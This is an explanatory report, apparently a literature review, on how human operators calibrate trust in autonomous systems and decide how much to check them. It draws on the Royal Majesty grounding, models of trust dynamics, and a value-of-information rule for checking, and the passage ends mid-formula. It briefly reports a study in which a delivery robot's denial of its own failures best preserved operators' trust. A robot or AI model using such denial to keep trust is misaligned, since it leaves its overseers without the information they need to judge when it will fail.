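# How operators calibrate trust and information demand in explainable autonomous systems

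## Operators, opaque systems and the two decisions they face

People who supervise autonomous systems are responsible for results that they did not produce and can only partly inspect. Examples include a ship's officer monitoring an autopilot and a programmer whose software agent writes most of the code. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examined this problem in factories, cockpits and control rooms long before modern AI. Much of their research concerns how far people trust an automated system and how closely they check its output before acting on it. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to build systems whose outputs come with reasons, have since studied whether those reasons help people tell good outputs from bad ones.

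### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought the ship was in the shipping lane, 17 miles away. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traced the navigation error to an antenna cable.

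About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's satellite navigation (GPS) receiver worked loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading. This method doesn't account for sideways drift from wind and sea, which were slowly pushing the ship west-southwest. The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. Nothing changed on the console, where the map display still showed the ship on its track. The board says the problem went undetected for more than 34 hours, but that figure covers the whole passage from the pier. About 33 and a half hours passed after the first loss of signal.

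Every hour the officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, as the master had instructed. This looked like a check, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plot agreed with the map display wherever the ship really was. The screen they read the coordinates from showed "DR" the whole time, and they knew what the letters meant. Twelve years earlier, Bainbridge (1983) had written in *Ironies of Automation*, about operators required to keep a log, that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

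The autopilot's position alarm had the same flaw as the hourly plot. It compared the receiver's position with one the autopilot calculated itself, and sounded if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they never differed.

The ship's Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, could have exposed the error. It showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the board found no sign that it had malfunctioned on the way. The second officer thought of it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with the ship being many miles off its track by then. The board concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

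Evidence from outside the ship did not help either. The chief officer saw a radar echo when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the lane and took it for that buoy, but it was probably another one about 15 miles away. The second officer never saw the next buoy in the lane but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights and later blue and white water dead ahead, the second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

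The board named the officers' "overreliance" on the automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's inaction. The officers' high trust in the GPS was reasonable, since the system had worked well for three years. But that record did not justify giving up the second source, when checking the Loran-C would have taken almost no effort.

An operator must decide how far to trust the system and how much to ask or check before acting on its output. These decisions are easy to confuse because trust makes checking feel unnecessary, an effect that experiments on complacency have measured. But how much trust a system deserves depends on how well it performs, while how much checking is worthwhile also depends on how serious a mistake would be, how much time and effort the check takes, and whether it could reveal the mistake, which the officers'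 hourly check could not.

### Trust, reliance and information demand

An operator is a person who supervises an autonomous system and can accept, reject or override what it does. The term covers both a ship's officer on the bridge and a programmer using a software agent.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust, in substance, as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or leaving it in control. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. A pilot may trust an autopilot but not use it because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An overloaded operator may rely on a system she does not much trust because she cannot do everything herself. A log of accepted outputs therefore records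 reliance, and researchers have to measure trust some other way, usually by asking operators.

Operators overtrust a system when they trust it more than its capability warrants, and undertrust it when they trust it less than its capability warrants (Lee and See call undertrust "distrust"). Trust calibration is both the match between trust and capability and the process of matching them.

Researchers call the corresponding faults of behaviour misuse and disuse, terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is failing to use automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms commonly cause disuse, because designers set an alarm to miss nothing and forget how rare the event is, so most of the alarms are false and people start to ignore them. Lee and See give the example of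 paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the remaining tasks. The Royal Majesty's officers were guilty of misuse. Some of the board's other findings come closer to abuse: the owner had bought no formal training on the bridge system, and the installer had never connected the GPS receiver to a loud external alarm.

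Transparency and explanation are also easy to confuse. Transparency means showing what the system is doing, perceives or plans, while an explanation says why it did or recommends something. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, separates them mainly by time. In its usage, transparency shows the present, while an explanation generally covers the reasoning behind a past action or recommendation. The committee believes that in fast work people decide mostly on what the display shows them now, and that explanations mostly improve their understanding for the next occasion. When there is time to read an explanation before acting, it can affect the decision itself. The letters "DR" on the Royal Majesty were a very poor form of transparency, shown in small type in another room. An explanation would have added that the receiver was estimating its position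 because it had lost the satellite signal.

Information demand is the amount of information an operator seeks before accepting an output, whether by looking at raw data or by requesting explanations. This report uses the term for convenience because the literature has no single word for this behaviour, and researchers study it separately as monitoring, verification and explanation seeking. Checking is narrower and means comparing an output with independent evidence before acting on it. The hourly plots on the Royal Majesty were not checks by this definition.

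### Why nobody can inspect everything

If operators could examine every output fully, trust would hardly matter. Several things prevent it, and they tend to occur together.

Current systems are opaque partly because of how they are made. MYCIN, an early expert system, ran on rules that people had written, and it could print the chain of rules it had used to reach a conclusion. A deep learning system gets its behaviour from training and has no such chain to print. The National Academies committee describes these methods as inherently hard for people to understand and similarly hard for machines to inspect.

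Speed is an older obstacle. Bainbridge called the job of monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task". She argued that if a decision can be fully specified, a computer will make it faster than a person can and take more into account. The person therefore cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear why the person's judgement of the result should be trusted.

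This goes a little too far as a general claim, since some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. The crew of the Royal Majesty could have compared the receiver's answer with the Loran-C without redoing its calculations. Her argument applies in full where there is no independent evidence, or no time to look at it. Defence against drones can be such a case. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the defence company Epirus, said on a conference panel that trust in the system is crucial once the time to respond has shrunk to seconds. A supplier has an interest in saying so, but the time constraint is real, and an operator with only seconds to respond can draw only on trust formed beforehand.

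One operator may also have to control several machines at once. In November 2026, the US military announced progress on software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The news site Texty reported the same month in *Ціла група дронів одночасно* ("A whole group of drones at once") that Ukrainian troops already control whole groups of drones at once to carry supplies to the front.

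The ratio of vehicles to operators is already high on the roads. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a letter in which Senator Ed Markey asked makers of autonomous vehicles how safe their remote operations were. Waymo published its figure two weeks after that letter. Its assistants do not watch the cars continuously but answer questions the cars send, and the driving system may use or discard each answer. They are a borderline case of an operator, because the car's requests determine when they look.

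In software, the obstacle is the volume of code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study of practitioners in which one participant's weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. These agents are programs that write code and run commands on the user's machine, and they are now common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller.

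In a survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. An action such as running a shell command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code the developer reviews. The same person's information demand can therefore vary with the kind of output.

Calibration is also hard to judge from approvals alone. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests, and that asking for approval of each action is no longer the default for individual and team subscribers. The 97% measures reliance, but a developer who examined every request with perfect judgement would have approved the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless.

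Finally, a system may change after an operator has learned to understand it. The National Academies committee expects that training people to understand AI systems accurately will become harder, because the systems can keep learning and change their behavior. An unchanged system can also meet conditions that its training did not cover. Either way, the operator's experience with it goes out of date, often with no sign that this has happened.

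Lee and See say that trust guides reliance on automation when a complete understanding of it is impractical, as it is under these conditions. How well trust guides operators depends on how closely it matches the system's real performance. Even a simple case shows that trust can be right on average and still not guide them well enough.

### A route planner

Suppose an operator supervises a fleet of delivery drones. Software proposes a route for each flight, and a route is right if the drone can fly it safely and arrive with charge to spare. The operator can accept the route or reject it and plan one by hand. Before deciding, she can check it against a map and the latest obstacle reports, or request an explanation from the software. The software is right on 95% of routes in clear weather and 70% in fog. The weather is clear for 80% of flights and foggy for the rest. These numbers are invented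 to keep the arithmetic easy.

Overall the planner is right on 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90 of its routes. Over 100 flights that comes to:

| Weather | Flights | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80 | 76 | 4 | 95% |
| Fog | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

An operator who knows only the planner's overall record will expect it to be right nine times in ten. That estimate is correct on average, but it is 5 percentage points too low for flights in clear weather and 20 too high for flights in fog, where six of the ten errors occur.

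Learning the two separate figures would correct her trust, but she would still face the second decision. She would have to decide whether a 5% chance of a bad route justifies the minute it takes to open the map. In fog, where she has more reason to ask, she would need to know whether the planner's reasons look different on the six bad routes than on the fourteen good ones.

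## How operators set and revise their trust

The operator of the route planner may base her estimate of it on a month of watching it work, on the manual, or on a colleague's warning that it works badly in fog. Lee and See's model describes how such information turns into trust and then into reliance, and several later mathematical models draw on it.

### From information to reliance

In this model, information about automation concerns its performance, process or purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far, such as the share of the route planner's routes that turned out right. Process is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation, including whether the route planner takes visibility into account. Purpose is why its designers built it, and so whether the operator is using it as they intended. The route planner's purpose might be daytime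 deliveries over a city. A new operator often knows the automation's purpose before she has seen how it performs.

The operator forms beliefs from this information, for instance that the planner works well in wind but badly in fog. Her trust is an attitude based on those beliefs. Lee and See doubt that people arrive at trust mainly by calculation. People also judge by category, as when an operator trusts a tool because of who made it, and they react emotionally when automation does something unexpected. Lee and See think emotion influences reasoning about trust more than that reasoning influences emotion.

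Her trust then influences whether she intends to accept a route, as do her workload, her confidence in her own planning, the risk she sees and the effort involved. By accepting the route, she relies on the system. Flying it shows her whether it was right, and this new information about the system's performance starts the sequence again.

This loop can stop if an operator switches off an automatic pump controller and runs the pump by hand, because she then learns nothing more about the controller. Lee and See suggest this as one reason trust did not fully recover in one experiment after the automation improved. Automation that only points things out, such as a display that marks possible targets, is easier to judge when the operator isn't relying on it. The route planner falls in between, because the operator can see a route she rejects but never finds out whether the drone would have completed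 it.

Small differences in initial trust can also grow. One operator trusts a controller just enough to switch it on, sees it work and trusts it more. Another trusts it slightly less, stays in manual control and never sees the evidence that would change her mind. Lee and See think this may explain why people who use the same automation end up with such different levels of trust in it.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

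Suppose a planner is reliable 95% of the time in clear weather and 70% in fog, and 80% of flights are in clear weather. Its overall reliability is then 90%. An operator who trusts it at 90% in all weather trusts it 5 points too little in clear weather and 20 points too much in fog. A researcher who compared her average trust with the planner's overall record would call her perfectly calibrated, because the two errors cancel when weighted by how often each condition occurs (0.80 × 5 = 0.20 × 20 = 4).

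What she lacks is resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Two other operators help to separate it from calibration:

| Operator | Trust in clear weather (planner 95% right) | Trust in fog (planner 70% right) | Average over all flights (planner 90% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 92% | 82% | 90% |
| C | 75% | 50% | 70% |

Operator A has no resolution. B has a little, because her trust changes by 10 points when the planner's capability changes by 25. C's trust differs between the two kinds of weather by as much as the planner's record does, but she undertrusts it by 20 points in both. C looks like the worst of the three on average, but she may be the easiest to help because she only needs to be told that the planner is better than she thinks, whereas A has to learn how fog affects it.

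Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions or moments. An operator whose trust has high functional specificity trusts individual functions separately, such as the planner's obstacle avoidance and its battery estimates. Trust with high temporal specificity changes from moment to moment with the system's capability, including changes caused by the surroundings. Operator A's trouble with fog is an example of low temporal specificity.

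Whether operators trust each part of a system separately seems to depend partly on whether the parts look separate to them. Lee and See cite experiments with simulated process plants in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. People have less reason to make such distinctions when an AI assistant does every job through one interface. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant on three tasks of ten items each. They fixed its accuracy at 30% for grammar checking, 60% for travel planning and 90% for questions about pictures. Participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher.

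Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational benchmark. That seems too strict, since a system's record on one task is usually some evidence of its quality on another. In this experiment, though, an assistant's poor record on grammar was misleading, because the assistant went on to do better on both other tasks.

Strictly speaking, these participants reported beliefs about accuracy, which are the step before trust in Lee and See's sequence. Measuring these beliefs instead of trust is convenient because a researcher can compare an expected accuracy of 80% with the system's actual accuracy, while nobody knows what accuracy a trust rating of 5 out of 7 should match.

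### How one success or failure moves trust

In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray used a simulated pasteurisation plant to study how faults in automatic controllers changed operators' trust over time. Lee and See report that a first-order equation described these changes, meaning that a fault's effect is largest immediately and then fades by a constant proportion. In a hypothetical case where 80% of the effect remains after each trial, a fault that initially lowers trust by 10 points still lowers it by 8 points one trial later and by about 3 after five. When the effect fades faster, trust follows the current state of the automation more closely, so the rate of fading is a measure of temporal specificity. When a fault was permanent, however, trust kept declining until the operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

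Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, count experiences instead. Their model keeps two running totals, *a* for good experience and *b* for bad, and

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

A success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and a failure adds a different fixed weight to *b*. The starting values stand for whatever attitude the operator brings with her. (Formally, trust follows a Beta distribution, a probability distribution between 0 and 1, and the formula gives its mean.)

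Suppose an operator starts with *a* = *b* = 2, which gives her a trust of 0.50. Each success has a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 3. Ten successes raise her trust to 12/14 = 0.86. One failure then lowers it to 12/17 = 0.71, and she needs 18 more successes to bring it back to 0.86.

The heavier weight accounts for only part of that drop. If the failure had also had a weight of 1, trust would still have fallen to 12/15 = 0.80, a loss of nearly 6 points, while an eleventh success would have added only 1 point. When trust is already high, it has much more room to fall than to rise. A sharp drop after an error therefore does not by itself show that someone gives errors extra weight.

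Guo and Yang found that failures generally affected their participants' trust more than successes did. However, people differ in how they respond to a system's performance. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), a study of 51 participants who supervised a robotic system, classed 59.2% of them as ambivalent towards its performance, 32.6% as pessimistic and 8.2% as optimistic.

 

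The unequal weights have a lasting effect. After many trials the starting values stop mattering, and for a system that is right with probability *r* trust settles at

*r* × (success weight) / [*r* × (success weight) + (1 − *r*) × (failure weight)].

If a planner is right 90% of the time and the operator gives successes a weight of 1 and errors a weight of 3, her trust settles at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 0.75. That is 15 points below the planner's success rate, and watching longer doesn't close the gap. If she kept separate totals for fog, where the planner is right 70% of the time, her trust there would settle at 0.44. Her trust matches the success rate only if the two weights are equal. She has a fair reason to be careful, since a lost drone costs far more than a good delivery earns. But if she builds that into the weights, her trust mixes the chance of an error with its cost, and comparing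 it with a success rate no longer makes sense.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who flew four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat detector was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model learned from 38 people and then predicted the ratings of the remaining one, using that person's first ten ratings and one in every ten after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model based on Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for another called Optimo. Optimo normally also uses the operator's interventions, but Guo and Yang gave all the models only the drones' performance, so the comparison is a little unfair to Optimo.

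The model did not fit everyone. Some participants' trust swung up and down throughout, and four people reported very low trust almost all the time, whatever the drones did.

The model also gives old evidence as much weight as new. After 90 successes and 10 failures, the operator in the example has *a* = 92 and *b* = 32, and another failure lowers her trust by less than 0.02. Such a small change is sensible if the planner's ability is constant, as Guo and Yang assume, but not if the failure is the first error after a faulty software update. The order of events makes no difference either, so ten successes and a failure give 0.71 whether the failure comes first or last. However, Lee and See cite evidence that people trust and rely on automation less when it starts out unreliable and then improves, so early experience probably has a lasting effect.

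### Remembering cases and predicting errors

Fog has no place in a single pair of totals. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, instead model an operator who remembers individual cases. They use ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and decision-making. Each memory contains the situation, the choice and the outcome, and its strength depends on how often and how recently the operator had that experience:

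strength = log(sum of *t*^−0.5 over all past occurrences) + random noise,

where *t* is the time since each occurrence. An occurrence one unit of time ago contributes 1 to the sum, and one from 25 units ago contributes 0.2, so it takes five old occurrences to match a fresh one. To judge a new case, the model averages the outcomes of past cases, giving more weight to strong memories and to cases that resemble the new one. On a foggy morning, foggy flights would therefore count for more. Resolution comes from ordinary memory, without any special mechanism for trust.

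Lebiere and colleagues compared the model with data from 16 people who searched aerial images for a target. On each trial, participants chose between an automated pointer, which appeared at once but was right only 70% of the time, and a human commander's pointer, which took five seconds but was always right. They also saw the age of the data, the number of sensors that had detected the target, or both. The automation failed whenever the data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor, so someone who saw both facts could in principle predict every failure.

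People who saw one of the two facts rated the automation's reliability at 74% or 75% on average. Those who saw both rated it at 80% or 82%, depending on the format. The model's estimates ran from 77% to 81%. Lebiere and colleagues call the model's judgement well calibrated, although the true reliability was 70% throughout. The estimates were probably too high because people learn about automation from the occasions when they use it. With both facts on screen, the model chose the automation mostly when it was going to work, and the automation was right on 82% of those trials. An estimate of about 80% therefore matches what the operator has seen but overstates how well the automation would do if she used it every time.

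The researchers also simulated an attack that made the automation fail more often. They either spread the extra failures across the trials or concentrated about the same number in the first third. Concentrating them early raised the share of trials on which the model chose the commander from 40% to 49% when it had one fact, and from 27% to 34% when it had both. These results come from simulations, not observations of people, but they agree with the evidence on early experience that Guo and Yang's totals cannot reproduce.

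Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, define trust as an operator's confidence in predicting the automation's errors. In their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM), the operator compares the performance she expected with what happens. A match makes her more confident in her next prediction, and a surprise makes her less so. Their definition of trust differs somewhat from Lee and See's, because an operator can be certain that a system is about to fail and have no intention of depending on it.

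In an experiment by Carter and colleagues, students identified ships through a simulated periscope, with advice from an aid called SAM. The analysis included 93 of the 98 students recruited. SAM's advice was right for all the images in clear conditions, half of those in haze and none in fog, or half of the 96 images overall. One group heard the advice in a monotone, and a second heard it with rising and falling intonation at random. For the third, the voice sounded certain when the advice was right and uncertain on whichever part was wrong. The researchers told everyone beforehand that SAM had trouble in haze and fog, and taught the third group what the intonation meant.

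They measured how well participants separated good advice from bad with the statistic *d*′, which is zero when people accept right and wrong advice equally often and rises as the two rates move apart. The group with meaningful intonation averaged 4.54, compared with 2.06 for the monotone and 2.16 for the random intonation. For someone with no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice, 2.06 corresponds to accepting about 85% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, and 4.54 to about 99% and 1%. The group with meaningful intonation also trusted SAM more than the monotone group did (mean ratings of 5.39 and 4.55), although the advice was equally accurate. Giving SAM a humanlike face instead of a camera lens made no difference.

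The result supports the idea that people can work well with an unreliable system if they can tell when it is wrong. It is a fairly weak test of HATEM, because the voice revealed every error, and almost any theory would predict that people use a perfect warning once taught to recognise it. *d*′ also measures reliance, meaning which advice people accepted. However, older evidence supports the same idea. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error.

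Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced rail signallers who worked with software that sets routes for trains, and asked them about their trust in it. Understanding of the automation was the strongest dimension of trust, while laboratory studies usually put reliability and competence first. The difference may arise because railways only use signalling software that is already very reliable, so signallers have little reason to disagree about its reliability.

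### Ratings that stay where they are

In all these models, trust or expectations respond to what the system does. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment with the simulated assistant, participants saw after every item whether the AI had been right, and then said how likely it was to be right next time. On average, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. The Bayesian benchmark accounted for how much each participant had said a single success or failure would change their mind.

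*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found that the reported belief did not change at all in 67.3% of them, so the average of one half does not mean that people usually made cautious updates. Where the belief did change, it moved by about 95% of the Bayesian amount, but selecting only those trials is bound to make people look more responsive.

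Participants may also leave a rating unchanged because their belief has changed only slightly. Suppose a participant's initial belief is worth ten observations and, after nearly ten items, stands at 70%. One more success then justifies a rise of about 1.5 points, and many people would not bother to move a slider that far. But small changes cannot fully explain the unchanged ratings. Participants who never moved their rating had been just as surprised by their results as everyone else, and they ended up further from the truth, off by 29.5 points on average compared with 21.1 for the others. Constant ratings could mean that an operator has learned nothing or that she has stopped reporting what she learns.

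### How well trust predicts reliance

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance, which the paper calls dependence. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily use it more. This seems to contradict Lee and Moray, whose time-series equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance.

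The two results concern different questions. Lee and Moray tracked changes in reliance over time, and an operator may well use a controller less as her own trust in it falls, even if she still uses it more than a colleague who rates it higher. Their analysis also showed that reliance has inertia, so part of that 60% to 86% probably reflects people carrying on as before. In Carter and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between stated trust and good use of advice was 0.57 in the group with meaningful intonation and practically zero in the group with random intonation. When operators have no way to tell which advice is wrong, trusting the aid more or less does not help them pick out the errors.

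Self-confidence is the best-documented of the other influences on reliance. Operators tend to take manual control when they trust themselves more than the automation, and to hand over control when they trust the automation more. In one study that Lee and See describe, errors by a navigation aid reduced drivers' reliance more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be misplaced, as in another study where people trusted themselves more than automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

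Biswas and colleagues found that, with self-confidence held constant, a 10-point increase in belief in the AI's accuracy raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 21%. With that belief held constant, a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered the odds by about 14%.

Workload also affects whether operators use automation. Balfe and colleagues describe experiments with the simulated pasteurisation plant in which operators turned to unreliable automation during faults because they could no longer manage by hand. Among the signallers Balfe and colleagues studied, some dimensions of trust differed between those who intervened often and those who seldom did, but people at very similar workstations still behaved quite differently. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, adds task difficulty and previous experience as influences,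 at least for automation that is always on.

An operator's general disposition to trust automation matters most before the operator has any evidence of how a system performs. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation raised a participant's initial estimate of the AI's accuracy by 8.4 points out of 100. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4% of the failures of automation with constant reliability, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, but say this needs more study.

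### Trust can change without new results

An operator's trust can also change when the system has done nothing new. Performance is only one of the three kinds of information in Lee and See's model, and an explanation can supply the other two. An operator who learns that the planner checks every route against the latest obstacle reports has learned about its process. She may infer that its routes are better than she thought, even though she has not seen another one flown.

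Other people's opinions can also change an operator's trust. *TIP* (2023) extends Guo and Yang's model to teams, so that an operator adjusts her own totals when a teammate reports how far he trusts a robot. The teammate may be wrong, and even false information can affect behaviour. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to alarms, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were cancelled the effect.

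A machine's response to its own failure can also change trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a failed delivery by a construction robot lowered average trust by 19.5 points, to 57.0 out of 100. The robot then apologised and displayed a sad face, and trust rose to 65.6, regaining 44% of the loss without another completed delivery. Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, argue that the usual focus on calibration neglects the relational side of trust, and an effective apology is a good example of that side.

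*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) compared several responses to a delivery robot's failures. Long explanations were best at restoring trust, but denial was best at preventing its loss. The result for denial is a reason for caution, because a denial gives the operator no information about when the robot will fail next. Participants were also more likely to send the robot out on its own when their trust was high, so a response that protects trust can affect how people use the robot.

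Whether such a change improves calibration depends on what the operator can do with the explanation. Suppose her trust in the planner has just fallen to 12/17 = 0.71 after a bad route. A message that the software is normally very careful might raise her trust as much as three successes would, to 15/20 = 0.75, in fog and clear weather alike. If she learned instead that the route relied on an obstacle report from the previous evening, she could check the age of later reports and trust the planner less when they are old and more when they are fresh, provided that old reports really do lead to bad routes.

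## How much operators check, and how much they should

The operator of the route planner can use her estimate of its reliability to work out which routes are worth checking.

### When a check is worth its cost

Engineers who plan inspections weigh what they might learn against what the inspection costs. Straub (2013), in *Value of Information Analysis with Structural Reliability Methods*, uses the formal version of this comparison, the "value of information" from Bayesian decision theory. A very simple case of it covers the operator. It needs four quantities:

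- *p* is the chance, as she believes it, that the route is wrong.
- *d* is the diagnostic value of the check, the probability that it reveals an error when there is one.
- *L* is the loss she avoids by catching an error before she acts. For a route, this is the cost of a failed flight minus the cost of planning by hand.
- *c* is the cost of checking, including whatever she neglects in the meantime.

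If she accepts the route unchecked, her expected avoidable loss is *pL*. If she checks first, she pays *c* whatever she finds, and she still loses *L* when the route is wrong and the check misses it, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *d*). Checking is better when *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a failed flight is 100 units worse than planning by hand, looking at the map carries a penalty of 5 units, and the map reveals half of all bad routes.

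| What the operator believes | *p* | Value of checking (*p* × *d* × *L*) | Cost (*c*) | Should she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, planner 70% right | 0.30 | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| Clear weather, planner 95% right | 0.05 | 2.5 | 5 | No |
| Any weather, planner 90% right | 0.10 | 5 | 5 | No difference |

The operator in the last row trusts the planner equally in all weather, and she believes a check on any flight is worth exactly what it costs, so she has no reason to prefer checking or not checking. Checking all 100 flights, ten of which have bad routes, would cost her 500 and save 500 by catching five of the bad routes. Checking only the 20 foggy flights would cost 100 and save 300 by catching three. She can't find this better policy because she doesn't expect bad routes to be more common in fog.

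The rule also shows what was wrong with the checks on the Royal Majesty. The hourly plot had a *d* of zero, so it was worthless however likely a GPS error was. Suppose comparing the GPS with the Loran-C took $10 worth of an officer's time and would have exposed the error nine times out of ten. With $7 million at stake, the comparison was worth making if the chance of such an error was above about 1.6 in a million. Three years of good GPS performance could not have shown that the chance was lower than that.

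The rule simplifies by assuming that a check never leads the operator to reject a correct output, but an outdated map might make a good route look bad. If that happened on a tenth of the good routes, and each needless replanning cost 10, a check would cost an extra 0.95 on average in clear weather and 0.70 in fog. Neither decision changes, but the operator with uniform trust would now do slightly better by never checking.

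The rule also assumes that she accepts whatever she doesn't check. Someone who trusts the planner so little that she always plans by hand in fog gains nothing from finding errors in its routes. A check is useful to her only if it might persuade her that a route is good. Less trust therefore means more checking only until trust is so low that she doesn't use the planner at all.

Finally, the rule is based only on the current flight. The operator also learns about the planner from each check, which can improve her decisions about later flights. She therefore has a reason to check some clear-weather routes, particularly after a software update, even though each check isn't worth the effort for that day's flight alone.

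### Complacency needs a standard

Human factors researchers call insufficient monitoring or checking of automation *complacency*. A related term, *automation bias*, refers to making decisions by relying on a machine's advice instead of properly examining the evidence. It can produce commission errors, in which the operator follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which she misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

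Calling an operator's checking insufficient implies that some amount would have been sufficient. Researchers have often counted people as complacent for missing a failure or noticing it late, without establishing what that amount was. Moray and Inagaki objected to this in 2000. They wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

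Their argument applies, for example, to an operator monitoring a bank of dials. She can look at only one dial at a time, so she may miss a brief failure on another even if she divides her attention as well as anyone could. A researcher therefore can't tell whether she is complacent from the number of failures she misses, and has to compare how often she looks at each dial with how often she should. She is complacent if she looks at a dial less often than the optimum, and if she looks more often, she wastes attention that other dials need.

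Sampling theory gives one such optimum. To follow a signal whose fastest component repeats *W* times a second, an observer needs at least 2*W* readings a second, so dials that change quickly need more looks. Eye tracking shows that people come closer to this pattern when the fast dials are in the middle of the bank than at its edges. How often people look also depends on how conspicuous a dial is and how much effort it takes to look there, and the formula includes neither.

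The same difficulty affects the best-known finding about complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The cost *c* in the checking rule includes whatever the operator gives up elsewhere by watching the automation, which is very little when she has nothing else to do and a good deal when she has two other tasks running. A sensible operator would therefore monitor somewhat less under load. The review also found that experts show complacency and that simple practice does not remove it. This could reflect a persistent fault or a reasonable use of limited attention, and distinguishing the two requires comparing operators' monitoring with the optimum.

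Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, compared how participants divided their attention with the optimal strategy in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, so a researcher can measure how far a participant is from the one with the lowest penalty. The optimal strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This seems to contradict the checking rule, in which the value of a check rises in proportion to the chance of an error.

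Part of the difference is that watching a process is not like checking a single output. Suppose faults arrive at random at a rate of *λ* per hour, each costs *k* for every hour it goes unnoticed, and a look costs *c*. If the operator looks every *T* hours, a fault waits *T*/2 on average before she sees it, and her total cost per hour is

*c*/*T* + *λkT*/2.

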